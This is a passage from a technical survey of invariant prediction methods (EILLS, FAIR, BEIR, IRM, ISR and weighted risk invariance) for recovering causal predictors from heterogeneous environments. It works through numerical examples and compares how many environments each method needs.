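EILLS chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Q(β) = R(β) + γ·J(β)

R(β) is the average squared error over all environments, which is what pooled training minimises. J(β) is a penalty with weight γ:

J(β) = sum, over the inputs j with β_j ≠ 0, of the average over environments of (E[(y − βᵀx)·x_j])²

The expectation inside the penalty is the covariance between the prediction error and an input. Least squares in a single environment makes this covariance zero for every input it uses, so J(β) is zero exactly when, in every environment, β is the best linear fit on the inputs it uses. The penalty excludes inputs with a zero coefficient. In the running example, the error of the predictor x₁ is correlated with x₂, but this correlation adds nothing to the penalty because the predictor does not use x₂.

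The empty set also has no penalty, but its error is 1, compared with 0.50 for x₁. The main alternative is the pair {x₁, x₂}. No choice of its two coefficients fits both s = 1 and s = 2, and the smallest J it can reach is 0.0138. Its average error there is 0.27, which is 0.23 lower than that of x₁. The penalty outweighs this difference once γ exceeds about 17, and the minimiser is then the invariant predictor (1, 0).

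### The condition for identification

Let ε be the part of y that its true causes leave unexplained. An input biases the pooled fit if its covariance with ε, averaged over environments, is not zero. For x₂ the covariance is 0.5·s in each environment, so x₂ biases the pooled fit unless s₁ + s₂ = 0. Fan and colleagues prove that the invariant coefficients uniquely minimise Q, for a large enough γ, if every set of inputs that contains one that biases the pooled fit has different best linear fits in at least two environments.

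Two environments can be enough, however many inputs there are. A set of k inputs has k unknown coefficients, and each environment imposes k equations, one for each covariance that should be zero. With one environment, the equations always have a solution. With two, there are 2k equations for the k unknowns, and a solution exists only if the best fits in the two environments are the same. Fan and colleagues contrast this with the linear theory of Arjovsky and colleagues, which requires at least as many environments as inputs.

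The condition is also close to the weakest possible. If it fails and the data are Gaussian, then for some set of inputs that includes a misleading one, the conditional mean of y is the same in every environment, as it is for the true set. A method that uses only conditional means cannot tell which set is the true one. The condition is only "near-minimal" because other aspects of the distributions may still differ.

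The condition does not require the causes of y to shift. ICP reports the intersection of the sets that pass its test, so it reports a cause only if every set without that cause fails. EILLS can instead eliminate such a set because its error is larger, but it lacks ICP's guarantee against false causes. If the environments change only the variance of x₁, EILLS selects the pair, as does any search for the most accurate invariant set.

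EILLS can use a change in the noise variance of y, whereas ICP's output is empty under such a change. Fan and colleagues analyse environments that differ only in this variance. In the running example with s = 1 throughout, if the variance is 0.5 in one environment and 2 in the other, the coefficient on x₁ alone is 1 in both. The best fit on the pair changes from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/3, 2/3), and the coefficient on x₂ alone changes from 0.50 to 0.71. EILLS therefore recovers x₁.

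### Bias against variation

The penalty weight that EILLS needs depends on two properties of each misleading set. Let Δₑ be the bias in environment e, meaning the best fit on the set in that environment minus the invariant coefficients. Using the set lowers the pooled error by at most some multiple of the squared average bias. It also incurs a penalty, because no single β matches the best fits of all environments. That penalty is at least γ times some multiple of the variance of the bias across environments. The invariant predictor therefore wins when γ exceeds, up to constants,

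(squared average of Δₑ) / (variance of Δₑ)

With two equally weighted environments, this is |Δ₁ + Δ₂|² / |Δ₁ − Δ₂|². In the running example, the pair has bias (−1/3, 1/3) at s = 1 and (−2/3, 1/3) at s = 2, so the ratio is 13. If the second environment has s = 1.1 instead, its bias is (−0.38, 0.34), almost the same as in the first, and the ratio is 483. Fan and colleagues simplify the square root of the ratio to |s₁ + s₂| / |s₂ − s₁|, again up to constants. Squaring this expression gives 9 in the first case and 441 in the second.

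Heterogeneity is strong when the misleading relation varies a lot compared with its average size. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with the cows and camels. If 90% of the animals stand on their usual background in one collection and 60% in the other, a moderate γ is enough. A moderate γ is also enough for 51% and 53%, because the association is weak. With 90% and 89%, γ must be much larger. If one takes the percentage points above 50 as a rough measure of the bias, the ratio of its squared average to its variance is about 3 for the first pair, 4 for the second and 6,200 for the third.

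For x₂ alone, the square root of the ratio has a further factor of 1/|1 − s₁s₂|. This factor is 1 when s₁ and s₂ are 1 and 2, but 10 when they are 1 and 1.1, so the simplified ratio for x₂ alone rises to 44,100. The table gives the weights that the objective requires with unlimited data, and the errors are those at the coefficients that minimize J.

| Environments | Inputs used | Average error | Smallest J | γ above which x₁ wins |
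|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 and 2 | x₂ | 0.36 | 0.017 | 8 |
| s = 1 and 2 | x₁ and x₂ | 0.27 | 0.014 | 17 |
| s = 1 and 1.1 | x₂ | 0.48 | 0.0000056 | 4,200 |
| s = 1 and 1.1 | x₁ and x₂ | 0.32 | 0.000074 | 2,400 |

With the similar environments, EILLS chooses x₂ alone when γ is between about 2,300 and 4,200, which is worse than using both inputs or only the right one. The general theorem's sufficient threshold is far higher than these examples need. It also contains the inverse cube of the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrices, and for s = 1 and 2 it is about 9,400, although 17 is enough.

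### When two environments agree by coincidence

At s₁·s₂ = 1 the extra factor becomes infinite. This happens in the earlier case of s = 2 and s = 1/2, where x₂ alone has the coefficient 0.4 in both environments, so its penalty is zero for every γ. The errors of 0.4·x₂ are 0.2 and 0.8, which average 0.5, the same as the error of x₁. EILLS therefore has two minimisers, x₁ and 0.4·x₂. In a new environment with s = −2, x₁ still has an error of 0.50, while 0.4·x₂ has an error of 3.4.

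In this case, the sets with a constant conditional mean are the empty set, {x₁} and {x₂}. The pair {x₁, x₂} is not invariant, although Fan and colleagues write that all the sets are. Its best fit is (1/3, 1/3) at s = 2 and (8/9, 2/9) at s = 1/2.

The tie depends on equal weights. If 60% of the data come from the environment with s = 2, the average error of 0.4·x₂ falls to 0.44 and EILLS selects that predictor. A third environment removes the problem unless its s is also 2 or 1/2, because only those values give the coefficient 0.4. Comparing whole distributions, as noted earlier, also removes the problem and needs no new data.

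Whole distributions do not always help, however. In a variant that Fan and colleagues describe, x₁ also influences x₂ directly and the environments differ only in the noise variance of y. A concrete case is

x₂ = −x₁ + 3·y + noise of variance 1

with x₁ and y as in the running example. The coefficient of y on x₂ alone is then 1/3 whatever the noise variance of y, and the residual variance is always 1/6. The distribution of y given x₂ is therefore constant, while its distribution given x₁ changes with the noise. A test of whole distributions keeps x₂ and rejects x₁. EILLS also chooses x₂, unless the noise variance of y averages less than 1/6.

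Such exact cancellations need finely tuned coefficients. Near-cancellations are less rare, and the pair s = 1 and 1.1 shows what they cost.

### What weak heterogeneity costs in data

With n observations from each of E environments and p inputs, Fan and colleagues bound the distance between the EILLS estimate and the invariant coefficients. If the smallest true coefficient is not too close to zero, the bound is, up to constants,

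γ · (√(p/(nE)) + p/n)

The square root is the usual rate of linear regression on all nE observations, so searching for invariance requires little extra data when γ is moderate and the number of environments is modest. But the bound grows in proportion to γ, and γ has to exceed the ratio of bias to variation. Weak heterogeneity therefore requires more data even when the number of inputs stays the same.

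In the running example, rejecting x₂ alone by its coefficients requires the gap between them to be large relative to sampling noise. At s = 1 and 2, the coefficients are 0.50 and 0.40, and the gap reaches two standard errors at about 120 observations per environment. At s = 1 and 1.1, the coefficients are 0.500 and 0.498, and reaching two standard errors takes about 350,000. Comparing the residual variances in this second case, 0.50 and 0.45, would take only about 1,600, so a method limited to linear fits can miss much of the evidence.

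A misleading input does damage when it causes a large bias that hardly varies across environments. If its covariance with ε is instead at most δ in every environment, removing it takes on the order of p/(δ²E) observations per environment when δ is small. With fewer observations, the estimate may include the input, but the error bound still holds because the resulting bias is also small.

More data also raise the largest usable value of the weight γ. Fan and colleagues simulated two environments with 12 inputs, three of them causes of y. With 300 observations per environment, any γ between 15 and 3,000 kept all three causes and excluded every descendant of y. Above about 4,000, the estimate dropped two of the causes. Sample covariances are never exactly zero, so each additional input adds some penalty by chance, and a very large γ makes that penalty large enough to exclude inputs.

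In the same simulation, the squared error of the pooled coefficients stayed near 4 regardless of sample size. EILLS, with γ fixed at 20, had a squared error of about 0.1 at n = 200, and the error continued to fall as n grew. ICP selected almost nothing even at n = 1,000. Anchor regression, which is designed for environments that differ by additive shifts, gave nearly the pooled solution, and invariant risk minimisation differed only slightly from it. Fan and colleagues had tuned the competing methods' penalties using the true coefficients, which an analyst would not know.

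EILLS leaves some harmless inputs in the model, such as variables unrelated to y. When there are more inputs than observations, adding a penalty for each input used removes them. Selecting exactly the true causes then requires n to be large compared with k·log(p)/β²_min, where k is the number of causes and β_min is the smallest true coefficient in absolute value. Finding the minimiser is also difficult because the original algorithm searches all subsets of the inputs. A later section covers computation.

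### Nonlinear relations and the adversarial test

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* extends the method to relations of any shape. Its estimator, FAIR (focused adversarial invariance regularisation), trains a predictor g against one opponent per environment. Each opponent is a function f that sees only the inputs g uses, and it looks for a pattern in the errors of g by maximising

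E[(y − g)·f − f²/2]

For given values of those inputs, the best f is the average error of g, E[y | inputs used] − g. The maximum is half the mean square of this difference. The predictor minimises its own pooled error plus γ times the sum of these maxima. The second term penalises any difference between the predictor's output and the conditional mean in some environment.

In the running example, the pooled fit on x₂ alone is g = (3/7)·x₂. At s = 1, where the best coefficient is 1/2, the opponent's best choice is f = x₂/14, which gives a penalty of 0.005. At s = 2, where the best coefficient is 2/5, it is f = −x₂/35, with a penalty of 0.002. For g = x₁, the best f is zero in both environments, so there is no penalty. When g and f are both linear, FAIR targets the same linear invariance as EILLS. When both are neural networks, FAIR can detect a curve that changes between environments even if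 its best linear fit stays the same.

The identification condition carries over from coefficients to functions. If adding a set of inputs to the true set changes the pooled regression function, the conditional mean of y given that set must differ between two environments. It must differ at input values that both environments produce, because the means can only be compared there. The ratio of bias to variation again sets the threshold for γ. For a large enough sample, the error shrinks at the same rate as if the true inputs were known in advance. This rate depends only on how complicated the stable relation is, even when the misleading relations are much more complicated.

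For structural causal models without hidden variables, *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments* identifies which interventions satisfy this condition with the causes of y as the true set. Apart from degenerate cases, it is necessary and sufficient to intervene on every child of y that has no other child of y among its ancestors. In one of its examples, y has the children x₆, x₇ and x₈, and x₇ is an ancestor of x₈, so intervening on x₆ and x₇ is enough. Because x₈ depends on x₇, a change in how x₇ responds to y also changes the relation between x₈ and y.

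ICP needs interventions upstream of y, while FAIR needs interventions on the effects of y, such as changing s in the running example. ICP therefore suits experiments that can disturb only the causes of y, and EILLS and FAIR suit data in which the effects vary. If some effects of y stay undisturbed, FAIR keeps them as "pragmatic direct causes". Their relation to y remains reliable as long as future interventions affect only variables that the training environments already disturbed.

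Prior knowledge about the stable relation can substitute for additional environments. If the relation is known to be linear, the predictor can be linear while the opponents are neural networks. The penalty then applies to any misleading set whose relation to y is curved, and under suitable conditions a single environment is enough to identify the causes. This is consistent with the earlier impossibility result, which relies on a Gaussian distribution in which every relation is linear.

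FAIR avoids searching all subsets of inputs by giving each input a random on-off switch. It replaces the switch with a smooth approximation so that gradient methods can adjust the probability that the switch is on. In a simulation with 70 inputs and two environments, the squared error of pooled least squares stayed near 1.5, while FAIR's was about 0.01 at n = 1,000. FAIR's adversarial training was unstable and converged more slowly than ordinary least squares, but refitting on the selected inputs brought the error close to that of a regression on the true causes at n = 5,000.

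The method also recovered causes in a physical device, a tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarisers to an infrared sensor. The target was the sensor's reading, and five of the 11 candidate inputs caused it: three light intensities and the two polariser angles. With 1,000 observations from each of two environments, FAIR with neural networks recovered all five, while a nonlinear version of ICP selected no inputs. The linear version of FAIR missed the angles, whose effect follows the squared cosine of their difference.

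### Modelling the misleading relations

EILLS and FAIR penalise variation without describing it. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, model both kinds of relation at once. Each input takes one of two roles. It is either a cause, with one coefficient in the equation for y shared by all environments, or a variable that responds to y, with a separate coefficient in each environment:

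x_j = μ_j + α_j·y + noise

The method, BEIR, computes the probability of each role given the data. Its prior makes the roles mutually exclusive, so an input can have a shared coefficient or nonzero α's, but not both. Treating an input as an effect takes E coefficients, while treating it as a cause takes one, so the effect role is favored only if it fits the data well enough to justify the extra parameters.

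Because the model also shares the noise variance of y across environments, it can separate x₁ from x₂ in the coincidence at s = 2 and 1/2. But its identification result, unlike that of EILLS, assumes that leaving out true causes changes the mean or variance of the residual of y, which requires the causes to shift. They do not shift in the running example. There, a model in which x₁ is an effect of y, with x₁ = y/2 + noise of variance 0.25, fits exactly as well as the true one. Any preference for the true model therefore comes from the prior, which tends to favour one shared coefficient over two separate ones.

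BEIR also assumes that the causes are independent of one another. This helps distinguish causes of y from its effects, because independent causes are uncorrelated while effects are correlated through y. Zhang and colleagues find that, under their simplified model, even identical environments can suffice if there are at least two causes. The assumption also rules out a stable effect that EILLS would accept as an input, such as x₂ when s never changes, because x₂ is correlated with x₁. In real data, however, causes are often correlated.

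In the simulations with a single cause, heterogeneity was decisive for recovery. Two identical environments gave poor recovery at every sample size tested. Adding a third environment, in which every misleading coefficient had the opposite sign, improved recovery sharply. Three environments with 25 observations each gave better recovery than two identical ones with 50 each, although the total sample was smaller.

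Zhang and colleagues prove that the probability BEIR assigns to the true set approaches 1 as data accumulate, even though the fitted model ignores any direct influence of the causes on the misleading inputs. The proof requires this influence to be weak compared with that of y. They also prove that when Bayesian variable selection is applied to pooled data, the probability of the true set becomes negligible compared with that of the set of all inputs as data accumulate, unless the misleading effects cancel on average. Inputs unrelated to y fit either role, so a second step, BEIR+, removes them with an ordinary variable-selection method.

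The simulated data had two causes, eight misleading inputs, four irrelevant ones and 50 observations per environment. The table shows how often each method found exactly the two causes. Bayesian invariant prediction is an earlier method that scores candidate sets on pooled data.

| Environments | BEIR+ | EILLS | Bayesian invariant prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 1% | 3% |
| 4 | 90% | 6% | 17% |
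| 6 | 95% | 7% | 40% |

The comparison favours BEIR+, because the data follow its model closely and the other methods ran with default settings. EILLS found 52% of the true causes with two environments but 15% with six, while its false selections almost disappeared. A penalty too heavy for 50 observations would produce this pattern.

Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on measurements of 11 signalling molecules in human immune cells under 14 perturbations, using a consensus network from the biological literature as the reference for true causes. ICP selected nothing. BEIR found between 39% and 81% of the reference causes for the eight reported targets, whereas EILLS found at most 4% for seven of them. Yet EILLS had the lowest prediction error on held-out perturbations for five of the eight, so finding more of the causes did not ensure better prediction in these data.

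## How many environments are needed when features are learned

ICP, EILLS and FAIR all select from a list of input variables, which does not help when the inputs are pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to learn the features instead, and much of the later theory is about IRM. Two environments can be enough to select variables, but learning features often requires many more, because a learner that can combine inputs freely has more ways to produce a feature that looks invariant by coincidence.

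### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM trains a representation Φ together with a predictor w on top of it. The objective has two levels:

minimise, over Φ and w, the sum over environments of R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every environment e, no other predictor on top of Φ has a lower error than w

R_e is the expected error in environment e. Solving this directly is impractical, because each candidate Φ poses a separate optimisation problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore derived a simpler objective, IRMv1, in which w is linear and a penalty replaces the constraint. An obvious penalty is the distance between w and the best predictor in each environment, but it behaves badly. With the features x₁ and c·x₂, the best weight on the second feature grows without limit as c approaches zero. The distance therefore jumps at c = 0, which is the value the method should find. The gradient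 of the error has no such jump. Since scaling Φ up and w down leaves the predictions unchanged, they also fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself:

minimise, over Φ, the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ·(derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²

The penalty is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor would not lower the error in any environment. For squared error, this means E[(y − Φ)·Φ] = 0 in each environment. If the variables have mean zero, the prediction error is then uncorrelated with the prediction.

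In the running example, the predictor x₁ meets this condition at s = 1 and s = 2, but so does the mixture

−(2/7)·x₁ + (3/7)·x₂

The mixture's error is 0.71 at s = 1 and 0.29 at s = 2, which averages to exactly 0.50, the same as for x₁. Because the data are Gaussian, the mean of y given the mixture is the same function in both environments, so the mixture also satisfies the original two-level constraint. With linear features, IRM therefore has two minimisers. At s = −2, the mixture's error is 4.2, while the error of x₁ is still 0.50.

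EILLS requires the error to be uncorrelated with every input in use. It rejects the mixture because the error is correlated with both inputs, even though the two contributions cancel in the mixture. A third environment with any other value of s also rules the mixture out.

### The general position condition

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a theorem for linear models on when invariance across the training environments implies invariance across all environments. It covers scrambled inputs, where each observed input is a linear mixture of invariant and environment-specific variables. Let d be the number of inputs X, r the number of independent features that Φ produces, and ε the noise in y. The theorem requires environments in "linear general position of degree r", a condition with two parts:

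- There are more than d − r + d/r environments.
- For every non-zero vector v, the vectors E[XXᵀ]v − E[Xε], one from each environment, span more than d − r dimensions.

The proof is by contradiction. If Φ gave an invariant predictor other than the true one, it would map all these vectors to zero for some v. But a representation with r independent features can map at most d − r dimensions to zero. If there are enough environments, the second part fails only for exceptional covariance matrices.

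With 100 inputs, the theorem requires more than 199 environments for a single feature, more than 100 for ten features and more than 52 for fifty. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. With two inputs and a single feature, the theorem requires four environments, but three are enough in the running example. Arjovsky and colleagues called the theorem pessimistic because far fewer environments sufficed in their experiments. In a simulation with 20 inputs and three environments, IRM gave more accurate coefficients than pooled training and ICP in all eight variants.

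### Colored MNIST

The best-known test of IRM is Colored MNIST, an artificial task that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits:

1. Give each image the label 0 if it shows a digit from 0 to 4, and 1 otherwise.
2. Flip the label with probability 0.25.
3. Colour the image red or green according to the label, but use the wrong colour with probability 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

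In training, colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy on average, and the digit's shape predicts it with at most 75% accuracy. In the test environment, colour predicts the label with only 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracies averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |
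| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRM came within about six percentage points of a model that never saw the colours, but the comparison favoured IRM. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that IRM's settings were chosen for high accuracy on all three environments, including the test environment, while those for pooled training were arbitrary. When they reran the task with squared error and random settings for both methods, IRM still had a clearly lower test error. But the IRM model that scored best on the training environments did notably worse in the test environment than always predicting zero.

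### One environment more than there are varying dimensions

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, were the first to give a lower bound on the number of environments that IRM needs. In their model, a label y is +1 or −1 and produces two groups of Gaussian features:

z_c = y·μ_c + noise of variance σ_c²

z_e = y·μ_e + noise of variance σ_e²

The invariant features z_c have the same mean μ_c and variance σ_c² in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the environment-specific features z_e vary. The learner sees only a mixture x = f(z_c, z_e). "The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that, for a linear f, unlimited data and conditions that exclude degenerate cases, the optimal invariant predictor is the best solution of the IRM objective if and only if there are more than d_e environments, where d_e is the number of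 dimensions of z_e. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means μ_e, some solution that uses z_e has a lower training error than the optimal invariant predictor.

Suppose the varying features z_e have the same variance in every environment, and let p be a direction in their space. The best classifier on the feature p·z_e then changes between environments only if the feature's mean, p·μ_e, changes. The feature therefore looks invariant whenever p·μ_e is equal in all training environments. With E environments, this condition gives E − 1 linear equations in the d_e components of p, which have a non-zero solution whenever E ≤ d_e.

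Suppose that d_e = 2, all variances are 1, and the two training environments have means (1, 2) and (2, 1). The sum of the two varying features, which corresponds to the direction (1, 1), has mean 3 in both environments. Its distribution within each class is therefore the same in both, and so is the optimal classifier on it. In a third environment with mean (0.5, −1), the sum has mean −0.5 and the best classifier on it has the opposite sign, which shows that the direction (1, 1) is environment-specific. No direction in the varying features has equal means in all three environments, so only the invariant features remain.

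The third environment's mean must not lie on the line through the other two means. For example, the coordinates of (3, 0) again sum to 3, so a third environment with that mean rules nothing out.

We add one invariant feature with μ_c = 1 and variance 1, and assume both classes are equally common. The table shows the error rates of the classifiers that are optimal in the first two environments.

| Features used | Error in the first two environments | Error in the third |
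|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 16% | 16% |
| Invariant feature and the sum | 1% | 46% |
| The sum alone | 2% | 64% |

All three classifiers satisfy IRM's constraint in the first two environments, and the second classifier scores best on the objective. The last row illustrates another theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues. With at most d_e environments, a predictor that uses only environment-specific features can satisfy the constraint and beat the invariant predictor in every environment where those features are informative enough. They expect complex data such as images to have far more varying dimensions than there are environments available.

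When the variances also differ, the conditions that rule out degenerate cases exclude more than isolated coincidences. Suppose z_c has mean 1 and variance 1 (for y = 1), and a single varying feature z_e has mean 2 and variance 3 in one environment, and mean 1 and variance 1 in the other. The mixture 1.21·z_c + 0.5·z_e then has mean and variance 2.21 in the first environment and 1.71 in the second. The best classifier depends on the ratio of mean to variance, which is 1 in both. If these means and variances change slightly, a mixture with the same ratio in both environments still exists, with different weights. Two environments are therefore not enough here, even though only one dimension varies.

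### Nonlinear mixing

For nonlinear f, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and fails elsewhere:

1. Draw balls around the class means of z_e in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the data.
2. Inside the balls, predict from the invariant features alone.
3. Outside the balls, predict from all features, as pooled training would.

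On training data, this predictor is almost identical to the invariant one, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. The share of the data outside the balls shrinks exponentially as d_e grows. With 100 varying dimensions, each with variance 1, and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance of a case from its mean, fewer than 4 cases in a million fall outside. But in a new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, nearly every case falls outside. The predictor then behaves like one trained on pooled data, and if the misleading correlations are reversed strongly enough, it is wrong about 97% of the time.

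When features are learned, adding environments does not help unless the training environments come close to covering the range of possible ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that even with such coverage, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) has no fundamental advantage, because training on the pooled data would work about as well. They extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including one that penalises differences in error between environments.

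The theorem proves that such a predictor exists and scores well, but not that training a neural network would find it. The construction also needs environments that barely overlap, as Kamath and colleagues note, because the representation has to identify which training environment a case resembles.

### The gap between the objective and the penalty

Kamath and colleagues find a different failure, in which the full objective identifies the right predictor but the practical penalty does not. They reduce Colored MNIST to two bits, X₁ and X₂. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the digit and differs from Y with probability α in every environment. X₂ stands for the colour and differs from Y with probability β, which varies between environments.

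Let α = 0.1, with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 in the two training environments. The full objective gives the predictor 0.8·X₁. The version with a linear w, which IRMv1 approaches as λ grows, gives a predictor that depends on the colour even more than the one from pooled training. The table shows each predictor's output for X₁ = 1 (the outputs for X₁ = −1 mirror these) and half its mean squared error.

| Method | Output if colour agrees | Output if colour disagrees | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
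|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full objective | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, linear w | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row does not have a stable relation to Y. When the bits disagree and X₁ = 1, its output is 0.29, but the true mean of Y is 0.38 in the first environment and 0.50 in the second. It satisfies the linear constraint because that constraint requires only that multiplying all outputs by one factor would not reduce the error. The outputs for agreeing bits are slightly too high and those for disagreeing bits too low, and these errors balance.

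More environments do not help in this example. For any fixed predictor, the constraint is a linear equation in β, so a predictor that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Adding environments with β below 0.28 leaves the solution in the table unchanged. But in the running example, the constraint is quadratic in s, and a third environment rules out the misleading mixture.

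The original Colored MNIST, which uses α = 0.25, does not have this problem. For predictors with this mirror symmetry, the same equations have a misleading solution only when α is below about 0.15. Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on coloured digits with α = 0.1. IRMv1 no longer outperformed pooled training but did about as well, although the theory predicted that it would do worse.

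They also show that the full objective can choose badly when several predictors are invariant. In their example, 0.3·X₁ and 0.3·X₂ are invariant in all environments. The loss of the first is always 0.47, while that of the second is 0.47 + 0.09·θ, where θ depends on the environment. If θ is negative in all training environments, IRM picks the second, although the first has the smaller worst-case loss.

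### Added conditions for classification

Classification poses a further difficulty when the invariant features fully determine the label, apart from random labelling errors. In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) argue that most datasets labelled by people are like this, because people label a cow by its shape, not by the pasture. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the colour depends on the label after a quarter of the labels have been flipped, so it contains information about the label that the digit does not. If the colour instead depends on the digit's class, IRM is no better than pooled training.

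No algorithm can guarantee success in a new environment if the invariant features have bounded values in training and a gap separates the classes. Suppose an animal's class depends on whether a single measurement exceeds a threshold, and no training case lies between 4 and 6. Every threshold in that interval fits all the training environments equally well, but a new environment may contain animals that measure 5. Linear regression does not have this problem because the slope estimated from one range of inputs also applies outside it. A guarantee for classification therefore requires that the invariant features in new environments take only values that also occur in training.

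That condition is still not enough for IRM or pooled training. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label equals an invariant feature that is 0 or 1, and a second feature usually takes the same value. Consider the rule that predicts class 1 when

x_inv + 0.5·x_spu > 0.75

The rule classifies every training case correctly, however often the second feature differs from the first, so no number of such environments rules it out. But it gives the wrong answer if a new environment contains a case with x_inv = 0 and x_spu = 2. IRM and pooled training are safe only if new environments stay within the joint range of the two features seen in training.

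The proposed remedy is an information bottleneck, which chooses, among the accurate predictors, the one whose output has the lowest entropy. The rule above carries unneeded information about the second feature, so the bottleneck removes that feature. Under the assumed model, the bottleneck succeeds with or without the IRM constraint when the invariant features determine the label and stay within the range seen in training. When the invariant features leave part of the label unexplained, the constraint is needed, because a misleading feature may be both simpler and more accurate than they are.

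In theory, combining IRM with the bottleneck covers both cases, but the experimental results were less clear. On a synthetic task where the invariant features determine the label, the error rates with three environments were 0.42 for pooled training, 0.45 for IRM, and 0.00 for both the bottleneck alone and the combination. With six environments, the bottleneck alone had an error rate of 0.02, while the combination had 0.43. The practical version of the combination penalises the variance of the output instead of its entropy, and it requires tuning the weights of two penalties.

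### Fewer environments from more of the distribution

IRM checks only whether the best predictor changes. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, however, the whole distribution of the invariant features within each class is constant. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, use this to find the invariant features with standard matrix computations. Their first method, ISR-Mean, has three steps:

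1. Compute the mean of the inputs for one class in each environment.
2. Find the directions in which these means vary, and discard them.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the remaining directions.

In the example above, the class means with the invariant feature placed first are (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 0.5, −1). Their differences span the last two dimensions, so removing those dimensions leaves only the invariant feature. ISR-Mean needs d_e + 1 environments, as many as IRM, and no mean may lie in the line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the others. Unlike IRM, it makes no assumption about the variances, and because it avoids IRM's non-convex objective, it always reaches its optimum.

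The second method, ISR-Cov, needs only two environments, whatever the value of d_e. It subtracts one environment's within-class covariance matrix from the other's. The invariant features contribute equally to both matrices, so the difference is zero in their directions and non-zero in all others. The method requires σ_e² to differ between the two environments.

Suppose the environments with means (1, 2) and (2, 1) have variances 1 and 2. Under IRM, the direction (1, 1) no longer appears invariant, but (1, 0) now does. Its mean and variance are both 1 in the first environment and both 2 in the second, so the best classifier using this direction is the same in both. ISR-Cov rejects the direction because its variance differs between the environments. With limited data, ISR-Cov becomes unreliable when the two variances are close, since sampling noise can hide the difference.

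Having more classes can also reduce the number of environments needed. In *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023) show that ⌈d_e/k⌉ + 1 environments are enough with k classes and d_e varying dimensions. Each class provides its own varying means, so with ten classes and 100 varying dimensions, 11 environments are enough. The means of one class must not repeat the information in another's, as they do in the two-class model, where one class is the mirror image of the other. Their regression version needs d_e + 1 environments and assumes that the invariant features determine the target without noise.

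Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, consider environments whose covariance matrices contain random variation in all directions. Their algorithm divides the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round, keeping the largest set of feature directions whose within-class covariances match across that group. A direction that matches by chance in one group is unlikely to match in the next, and each round removes at least about half of the remaining varying dimensions, so with high probability the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of d_e. Under the same assumptions, they prove that pooled training and IRM can still fail with up to d_e environments.

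They mention that an even simpler algorithm would need only a constant number of environments in their model, but they consider it too dependent on the model's details to be useful. ISR-Cov has a similar weakness, since its guarantee assumes that the variance of every varying feature changes by the same factor. A feature whose mean changes while its variance stays constant would pass its test.

All these reductions in the number of environments depend on the invariant features having the same distribution within each class across environments. The methods may therefore discard body shape in the earlier example, where the cows are of different breeds.

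*Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) allows the distribution of the invariant features to shift. The method reweights the cases so that these features have matching distributions in each pair of environments, then requires the weighted errors to be equal. For linear regression, the paper proves that this removes the environment-specific inputs if the environments outnumber those inputs and are in general position.

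The running example shows that the general position condition matters here too. The distribution of x₁ is the same at s = 1 and s = 2, so all the weights are equal. The predictor (1/2, 1/2) has an error of 0.375 in both environments, so it passes the test and has a lower error than x₁. Two environments are again not enough, even though only one input varies.

### Why the counts differ

The table collects the counts, writing d_e for the number of varying dimensions. All of them assume linear models and unlimited data.

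| Method | Number of environments | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| EILLS | 2 | The inputs are given variables, and the best fits on misleading sets differ |
| IRM, theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues | More than d − r + d/r | General position; any linear scrambling of the inputs |
| IRM, theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues | More than d_e | Gaussian features within each class; no degenerate cases |
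| Weighted risk invariance | More than d_e | Regression on given inputs; general position |
| ISR-Mean | d_e + 1 | Constant distribution of invariant features within each class |
| ISR with k classes | d_e/k + 1, rounded up | The same, with unrelated means across classes |
| Iterative feature matching | Grows with log d_e | The same, with random variation in the covariances |
| ISR-Cov | 2 | The same, with a common variance of the varying features that changes |

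The number of environments a method needs depends on how many predictors it has to rule out and how many equations each environment provides. EILLS gets one equation per coefficient from each environment, so two environments can be enough. A single learned feature of d inputs has d unknown weights, but IRM gets only one equation for it from each environment. In the example with means (1, 2) and (2, 1), each environment after the first removes one direction from a two-dimensional space, so recovery takes three environments. ISR-Cov compares whole matrices, so a single comparison can determine every direction.

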